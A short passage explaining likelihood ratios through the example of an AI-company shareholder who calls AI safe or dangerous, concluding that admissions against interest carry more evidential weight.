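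Suppose an engineer with shares in an AI company would call AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. Hearing him call it safe should hardly change anyone's mind, because he is only about 1.1 times as likely to say so if it is safe as if it is dangerous. Hearing him call it dangerous should count for more, because he would do so 20% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe, a likelihood ratio of 2. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who admits that a particular risk is smaller than she used to claim.
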